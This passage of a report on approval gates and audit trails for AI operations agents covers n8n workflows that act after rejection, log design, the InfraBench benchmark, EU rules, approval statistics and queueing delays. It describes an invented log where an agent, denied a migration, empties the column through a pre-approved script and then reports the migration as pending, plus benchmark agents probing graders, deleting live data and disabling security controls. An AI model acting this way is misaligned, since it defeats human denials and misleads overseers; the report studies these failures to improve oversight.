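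The losses did not occur in every framework. When Deng and colleagues replayed saved proposals through OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph, both completed the approved work in the comparable runs.

### Four workflows that acted after a rejection

The third part of the audit examined n8n, a tool in which users connect steps into automated workflows. The team selected 100 public workflows whose approval steps they could interpret. They could run 59 of these with both an approval and a rejection and compare the results. They intercepted the outgoing requests, so no real customer received anything.

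A rejection stopped the protected action in 55 workflows and failed to stop it in the other four. Three of the four acted without checking the approver's answer. One sent a customer a reply, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth followed a separate path after a rejection, but a step on that path set the item's status to "Approved". Changing "Approved" to "Pending" in that step fixed the workflow.

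Four of 59 is 6.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 16%. The team chose workflows it could interpret, so the rate among all n8n workflows could differ. All four would pass a review that checks only whether a workflow contains an approval step. To find the fault, a company has to press "reject" in a test copy and see what happens. This takes a few minutes per workflow and seems well worth doing for any approval step that controls changes to production.

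### What an audit trail must hold

In most of these failures, the system recorded the approver's decision correctly and then did something else. A useful audit trail therefore has to cover what happened before and after the decision. In their review of agents for network and IT operations, Bilal and colleagues set out a minimum record, shown in the first five rows below. The other three rows add what an investigator needs to judge a decision and follow its consequences.

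| What to record | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| Version of the policy | Which rules applied at the time |
| Evidence consulted, and where it came from | Whether the agent relied on something false or out of date |
| Tool calls, with arguments and outputs | What the agent tried and what came back |
| Proposed change and executed change | Whether the change that ran was the one under review |
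| Results of the checks that permitted the action | Which tests passed, and which nobody ran |
| Approver's identity, authority and the information on their screen | Whether the approver could have spotted the danger |
| Each denial, with its reason and scope | What the agent was no longer allowed to do |
| The agent's actions after the decision | Whether it finished approved work, repeated itself or changed approach |

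Other proposals support the additions. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) treats a human decision as evidence itself and records the approver's authority and the information they were shown. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) requires the record to include rejected approvals. Freezing a copy of the evidence, as Guarded Commits does, would preserve what the approver saw.

Logs can easily omit an action's arguments, and a record without them can be useless. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that AIMS, a current set of guidance, requires a log to include the requested action but does not require the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of a message. Without arguments, a log of the PocketOS deletion would show only that the agent had run curl.

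*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks developers to log an agent's reasoning, including plans it considered and dropped. These logs can help explain an odd sequence of actions, but a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, as the PocketOS "confession" showed.

The record also needs protection against tampering, since an agent with broad permissions might be able to edit its own log. One common method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so the later hashes no longer match if someone changes an old entry. But whoever controls the software that writes the log could rewrite the whole chain. *Hearsay* (2026), which examines whether outsiders can check a harness's records, therefore doesn't accept a chain that the harness signs itself and that covers only its own record.

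*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that another party hold a checkpoint of the chain, and that auditors compare the log with a second record that the agent doesn't write. For a production change, the cloud provider's log could serve as that second record. Even this comparison can't prove that the log is complete, because an event may be missing from both records.

### Why a list of decisions is not enough

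The following log is invented. It continues the example of migration 42, which would drop the "discount_code" column from a production database.

| Time | Action and arguments | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Run migration 42 on production | Denied by the on-call engineer. Reason: the month-end report reads this column. Scope: removing or emptying it in production by any means | Did not run |
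| 14:03 | Run migration 42 on production, same arguments | Denied by rule: same request, conditions still not met | Did not run |
| 14:05 | Read the production schema | None needed: autonomous tier | Ran |
| 14:08 | Run "cleanup.sh" on production | None needed: an earlier approval covers this script | Ran; emptied "discount_code" in 48,210 rows |
| 14:09 | Tell the user that migration 42 is waiting for approval | None needed | Sent |

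A list of decisions would contain only two denials of a migration, and the gate would appear to have worked. An auditor would also need the arguments to tell whether the second request was an identical retry or a narrower version that the engineer might have welcomed, and the results to rule out that the agent was retrying after a fault.

The list of decisions would omit the most serious action, at 14:08, because nobody had to decide on it. The agent used a script covered by an earlier approval to get the result it had been refused. The list would be the same if the agent had instead made a fresh backup at 14:08 and then stopped.

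To find the 14:08 action, an auditor needs a log of every action in the task, including those that ran without approval. The log has to link these actions to the denial through a shared identifier, and the denial needs a stated scope so the auditor can check whether any of them fall within it. The auditor also needs the output, because the name "cleanup.sh" doesn't show what the script did.

Some designs already include such links. In *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), each entry contains the result of every rule and an identifier that matches a request with its record. A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) connects a tool call to the session, the agent's plan and the credential used for the call. An investigator could then check which calls used a particular token after the agent changed its plan, which would be useful for an incident like the one at PocketOS.

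### How complete the records are

A well-designed log is useful only if people can find it after the incident. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 pairings of agent software and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a failed storage array. Each pairing was scheduled to attempt each task three times, for a total of 648 attempts. Action logs were available for 515 of them (79%).

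Ten pairings had logs for all 36 of their attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had logs for only 3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for only 1. Five pairings accounted for 128 of the 133 missing logs. All five ran in either Gemini CLI or Qoder CLI, but other models had complete logs in the same two programs. An operator can't assume that a product keeps usable records with one model because it did so with another, and should regularly compare the number of logs with the number of runs.

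The conditions also favored complete logging, since the researchers wanted the logs for their own analysis. The agents had full administrator rights and no approver, so the results don't show how completely systems record denials.

A language model reviewed the available logs after the runs and flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. In 22 of them, the agent was probing the benchmark's grading system. One agent ran the grading script and read the files containing its scores, and another downloaded the published solution twice. The other five included deleting live data from a database that the agent was supposed to repair, and turning off a security control across seven machines to get around one faulty profile. Checking only the final state of the system might have missed all of these actions.

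Gao and colleagues recorded the commands they flagged but kept no complete record of those they reviewed and cleared, so they warn that an unflagged command may never have been reviewed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had no flags, but it had only one log to review. An audit needs to record what it covered so that readers don't mistake missing reviews for good behavior.

The benchmark also shows why a log should include independent checks of the result. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the service worked again, but only 38.9% of the checks on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. The cleanup checks came from just two tasks. In one, a marker for an open incident remained in 53 of 54 attempts, though the service was often usable again.

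### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will impose logging and oversight duties on a narrow group of these systems. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Article 12, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, so it is unclear whether an infrastructure log must include denials. The law firm Taylor Wessing puts the minimum retention period at six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively and interrupt it. These duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025,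 updated October 2026). The original date was 2 August 2026, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the postponement did not change the oversight duties. Most operations agents will probably fall outside the rules. Under the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), systems intended solely for purposes such as automation or service efficiency do not count as having a safety function. In the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance, which accompany draft guidelines, a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data center falls within the rules, but one that manages trouble tickets does not.

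### What a trail can do for safety

An audit trail is most useful for finding out what went wrong. Deng and colleagues compare the decision, the agent's tool calls, the actions the harness started and the final state of the target system, and look for the first mismatch. If the agent never requested an approved action, the problem is in the model or its prompt. If the agent requested it but the harness never ran it, the problem is in the framework. If a refused action ran, some component is not enforcing the decision. Their tool correctly classified 120 simulated faults, but the team designed those faults itself, and real incidents can involve several faults at once.

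Audit trails also help establish who was responsible, as long as the agent has its own identity in the log. When an agent works under an engineer's account, as Amazon's Kiro reportedly did, a log that records only account names attributes the agent's changes to the engineer. Bilal and colleagues say responsibility stays with the deployment's owner, who chose the agent's permissions and designed the approval gate. They also recommend logging acceptance, modification, rejection, override and emergency bypass as separate events. A team could then see that its engineers bypass the gate in most outages and that the rule needs changing.

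Over time, the largest benefit of audits may be learning where the approval process makes mistakes. Denials that people later overturn suggest that it blocked safe changes, and approved changes that caused an outage suggest that it missed dangers. Neither reveals harmful actions that nobody noticed, so a company would also need to review a random sample of the actions that ran without approval.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log can contain personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. Bilal and colleagues recommend removing secrets before the model receives the data, because filtering the model's output afterwards is too late. They also recommend limiting how long the organization keeps the data.

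An audit trail can't stop an action in progress. The PocketOS deletion took one web request, and even a perfect log would have left customers stranded on Saturday morning. InfraBench's review also ran after the agents had finished and blocked nothing. Alerts based on the log can bring a person in sooner, which helps when damage builds up over many steps, but not when the first step destroys the data.

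A harness can, however, use the log to block the next action. It could have compared the script at 14:08 with the scope of the denial at 14:02 and held the script for approval. The log then becomes part of a gate, which, like any gate, can miss dangerous actions and block safe ones. The gate also depends on the log being available. *No Decision Without a Record* examines a strict version of this design, in which the gate blocks an action if it can't record the decision. This prevents unrecorded changes, but if an outage also takes down the logging system, the gate could block the repair that would end the outage.

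## Usage records and surveys: what waiting for approval costs

Even a working approval gate can delay a repair, because someone has to read the request and answer it. People who find the wait too long can switch the prompts off, and usage records from Claude Code suggest that many do. Nobody appears to have published similar records for agents that change production infrastructure. Queueing theory and older surveys of human teams are the best available guides to the problems waiting causes there.

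### What Claude Code users do with prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions. The company acknowledges that most of those requests were probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect approver would still approve 99%. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence of carelessness, because they approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

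Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts.

| What users did, mid-2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Had at some point switched prompts off, or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started with prompts switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |

The first share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are also very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python to run freely, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed arbitrary code to run. If they are shares of rule writers, about a quarter of all users did.

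These figures don't show how much risk people accepted. Some of the sessions without prompts may have run in disposable containers, where switching prompts off is reasonable. The 62% also includes anyone who clicked even once.

Auto mode, Claude Code's model-based check, ignores broad rules that would allow arbitrary code to run, but these rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. An engineer who leaves auto mode to check each production command personally may therefore get no prompt for a Python script that changes the live database. The engineer should delete such rules before relying on manual approval.

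### Why people reject plans more often than single actions

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan describes what the agent intends to do before it starts, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. A request to run one command often gives the user little to disagree with. Plans are also presumably much rarer than commands, so users can give each one more attention.

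The 39% figure is good evidence that people engage with plans, but it only weakly suggests that they would notice a dangerous one. People can also reject a plan because it lacks a feature or is clumsily designed, and Anthropic doesn't report why plans were rejected or how many of the rejected plans included a harmful step.

For production changes, the gap suggests putting one approval gate early, when an engineer chooses between approaches such as restarting a database and adding capacity. The few irreversible steps would still need their own gate. Requiring approval only for the plan would probably not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent decided to delete it midway through a routine task.

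### Harm and output in real sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval with harm under auto mode. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher under manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

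This comparison at least concerns real work, but it has serious weaknesses. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. If they flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up a larger share of all auto mode sessions than of all manual ones, reversing the comparison.

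Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, so users who follow this advice put the sessions most able to damage production in the manual group. That could produce a gap even if both kinds of approval worked equally well. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives an agent more chances to do harm, so the comparison may understate auto mode's advantage. The published figures aren't enough to determine which effect is larger.

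*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's blog, reports that among companies on the Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. It also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. However, people who adopt a new mode early may already have been the heaviest users, and a count of pull requests doesn't show whether the code worked. Even so, removing most interruptions very likely saves some time.

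Even satisfied customers don't use auto mode for everything. Vorwerck describes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who normally works in auto mode but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches AWS, live APIs or Terraform, a tool for defining infrastructure in code. Kunsman weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a similar program before auto mode existed. A small model approved about 90% of actions as routine, and the program sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack.

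### How a short review becomes an hour's wait

Suppose one engineer reviews the requests from all of a company's operations agents and can clear 20 an hour, or one every three minutes on average. Requests arrive at random times. If the review times also vary randomly, in a way explained below, the average time from request to decision is

average time to a decision = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

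At 10 requests an hour, this is 1/(20 − 10) of an hour, or six minutes.

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 3 |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 19 |
| 20 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

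The wait rises so steeply because random arrivals sometimes bunch together, and a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear the backlog. Going from 18 to 19 requests an hour doubles the average time to a decision, from 30 minutes to 60. At 18 requests an hour, taking less than ten seconds longer to read each one has the same effect, because the engineer can then clear only 19 an hour. A display that helps approvers find dangers but takes longer to read could therefore cause long delays at a busy gate.

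Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give a more general formula for the wait before a reviewer starts on a request:

waiting time = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) / 2] × average review time.

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). The simpler formula assumes that most reviews are short and a few are long, with c² = 1, and it includes the review time itself. If every review took exactly three minutes, c² would be 0 and the average time to a decision at 18 requests an hour would be 16.5 minutes. If a few very long reviews raised c² to 4, the average would be about 70 minutes. Sending complicated requests to a separate reviewer could therefore shorten delays.

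Bad approvals can also add to the queue, because in Bartolucci and Vivo's model the same people have to repair the damage. Suppose 1% of requests lead to an incident that takes the reviewer two hours to fix. This adds an average of 1.2 minutes to the three minutes each request already takes, so the reviewer can handle only about 14 an hour. At 15 requests an hour, the wait would grow without limit instead of settling at 12 minutes.

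The model also implies that safety checks could become less thorough when the queue is long, even if reviewers don't get tired. Time spent checking one request delays all the others, so a reviewer who wants to minimize the total cost will let more requests through unchecked and spend less time on the rest. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers.

### What the wait costs during an outage

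*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of deployed agents, found that 66% of respondents allowed response times of minutes or longer. Only 5 of the 20 deployments studied through interviews needed real-time responses. These figures measure how quickly agents respond, not how quickly people approve their actions, but they suggest that most tasks could tolerate a short wait for approval.

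An outage is different because failures continue while the agent waits. Suppose a shop's checkout is down, 200 orders fail every minute, and the agent has found a repair that needs one approval. If the reviewer receives 10 requests an hour, 1,200 orders fail during the average wait. At 18 requests an hour, 6,000 fail. If the repair needs three approvals, one after another, these losses triple. The higher request rate is also more likely during an outage, because several agents may be investigating the same fault and asking for changes at once.

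The formula gives a long-run average, so it could be wrong for any particular outage. A short outage may end before a queue builds up, but alerts tend to arrive in bursts, which make waits longer than the formula predicts.

A rough comparison can show when the wait is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a proposed repair is harmful, d the chance that the approver catches a harmful one, H the minutes of extra outage it would cause, and W the wait in minutes. The gate reduces expected downtime if

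p × d × H > W.

If 2% of proposed restarts would each add two hours of outage, and the approver catches half of them, the approval gate saves an average of 1.2 minutes per restart but delays each one by at least six minutes. For a change that could cause 30 hours of outage, the same probabilities give an average saving of 18 minutes, so the gate is worthwhile at 10 requests an hour but not at 18 requests an hour. These probabilities are invented, and the comparison leaves out harmless repairs that the approver refuses. It also leaves out permanent data loss, which can justify a gate however long the queue is.

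### Surveys of human change approval

Companies argued about the drawbacks of approvals long before agents existed. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program now part of Google, surveys people who work on software about how their teams deliver it. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) examined organizations where an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, had to approve significant changes. Respondents in these organizations were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval led to fewer failed changes.

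The survey also found that teams with more approvals released larger batches of changes less often. Slow approval might therefore make changes riskier, because a large batch tends to do more damage when it fails. People who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

*Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book based on the same research program, similarly found that external approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the rate of failed changes (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

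These are correlations in survey answers, and causation could partly run the other way. DORA observes that organizations often respond to failures by adding approvals, so fragile systems may produce both strict approval and poor performance. The finding still counts against the assumption that a formal sign-off must make production safer.

The surveys were also about people approving other people's work. An engineer who proposes a change usually understands the system and will have to help if the change fails, whereas an agent may have been working with the system for only ten minutes. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* still recommends review by a colleague on the same team, backed by automated tests, and warns against treating all changes alike. An on-call engineer who approves an agent's change to a familiar service is more like that colleague than an external board.

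The point about batches probably does carry over to agents. If each approval takes half an hour, an engineer has reason to tell the agent to put ten changes in one script and ask once. The approver then has to judge all ten together, and if something fails, it is harder to tell which change caused it.

DORA's recent work has concentrated on AI-assisted coding. Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, which draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses, argue that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) notes that AI use was associated with higher throughput in this survey, after being associated with lower throughput the year before, but was still associated with less stable delivery. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) warns that faster coding only moves the delay if the code then piles up in front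 of manual reviews, and that testing and change approval must grow to match. That advice comes from a guide to estimating financial returns rather than a new test of approval, and DORA's guidance on change approval still relies on the 2019 survey.

Companies that sell development tools also report growing queues. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from the newsletter of CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, analyzes more than 22 million test workflows from August 2026. It reports that AI has made starting work much easier than reviewing and integrating it, and that most teams aren't delivering any faster. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that median review time for pull requests rose 441% in its 2026 data, compared with 91% in its 2025 data. Both companies benefit if customers worry about this problem,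 and neither analysis covers approvals of live changes.

The queueing formula shows how such a backlog could arise. A reviewer who can clear 20 requests an hour and is busy 90% of the time receives 18 an hour. If pull requests rose by 25%, Anthropic's figure, that reviewer would receive 22.5 an hour. The queue for code review would keep growing, and the wait would offset the time saved by removing prompts.

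### Ways to shorten the wait

Limiting the number of requests is the most direct remedy. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and risk tier. It suggests tracking how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers.

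The formula can give a starting point for the limit. To keep the average time to a decision at or below ten minutes, the engineer in the example should get no more than 14 requests an hour. This limit leaves the engineer idle 30% of the time, which may look wasteful to a manager, and it delays the paused agents' work. Requests above the limit also need another route. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review AI-generated submissions, notes that an overflow route with too little capacity forms a second queue.

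Adding a second reviewer can cut the wait for approval by much more than half. If 18 requests arrive an hour and each engineer can clear 20, a second engineer reduces the average time to a decision from 30 minutes to less than four. However, the company has to pay for a second person on call, who must know the systems well enough to judge the requests.

Moving outage requests to the front of the queue takes fewer resources. At 18 requests an hour, an occasional urgent request would get a decision in about six minutes on average because it would wait only for the review already in progress. Other requests would wait longer, and the method fails if every agent marks its requests as urgent. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, points out that no ordering can stop a backlog from growing when demand persistently exceeds capacity.

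**Approving a plan once** replaces several waits with one. Suppose the 18 requests an hour come from three repairs with six changes each. If the agent asks for each change separately, a repair spends about three hours waiting. If an engineer reviews whole plans at ten minutes each, the average time to a decision is 20 minutes. This advantage shrinks if people reject many plans. At Claude Code's rejection rate of 39%, if the agent revises and resubmits each rejected plan, a repair would wait about an hour and a half for approval.

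An engineer who approves a whole repair plan at once gives up the chance to stop partway if a step shows that the diagnosis was wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authorization at every privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a change of context. A program can do much of this without asking the engineer again, by comparing each action with the approved plan and holding any that differ. But it can't recognize that a planned step has become a bad idea unless someone has already written a test for that.

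**Letting the agent do other work while it waits** makes a delay less disruptive but doesn't shorten it. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), an agent with a pending request can continue with other tasks, tell the user about the delay or plan alternatives. Once someone approves, the suspended action resumes with its original arguments. By then, the agent's own work may have changed the system. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions, handles this by treating human approval as new information rather than permission to run, and evaluating the action again under the current policy and state. The action can therefore still be denied after a late approval. An agent that keeps working can also send more requests to the same busy engineer.

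**Timeouts** put a limit on the wait, but a short one can turn a busy queue into a large number of automatic refusals. Under the assumptions above, the chance that a request is still undecided after t hours is

e^(−(service rate − arrival rate) × t).

With a ten-minute timeout, 19% of requests would expire if 10 arrived each hour, and 72% would expire if 18 did. The 72% figure would be lower if the harness removed expired requests from the queue, because the engineer would have fewer to read. Even so, a timeout chosen on a quiet day could block many of the repairs an agent proposes during an outage.

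Approving expired requests automatically would be much worse. An attacker, or an agent stuck in a loop, could get a dangerous action approved just by filling the queue. *ZeroGate* rules this out. When a deadline becomes impossible to meet, the system must postpone the request and report the delay, reject the request, or pass responsibility to someone else. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* lets the operator's policy define a safe default for each action. For a failing service, that default could be a smaller repair that already has approval, such as sending traffic to a standby copy.

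**Pre-approved emergency actions** skip the approval queue. A team could decide in advance that, while an alert is active, an agent may restart one service up to twice, add up to three machines, or return an application to its previous version. This is a "standard change" from human change management, with a limit on how often the agent can use it.

With pre-approval, the team gives up a person's judgment about the particular outage. A restart can erase evidence of what caused the fault, and adding machines can overload a database already under strain. A rollback that would be safe on Monday may break the application on Tuesday if someone has changed the database's structure in between. The pre-approval therefore needs conditions that the harness can check each time, such as an unchanged database structure, and an engineer should review those conditions whenever the system changes. DORA suggests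 the more ambitious goal of making the normal approval process fast and reliable enough to use in an emergency. For the engineer in the example, that would mean keeping the load near 10 requests an hour on ordinary days, so that an outage can add several more before the wait reaches 15 minutes.
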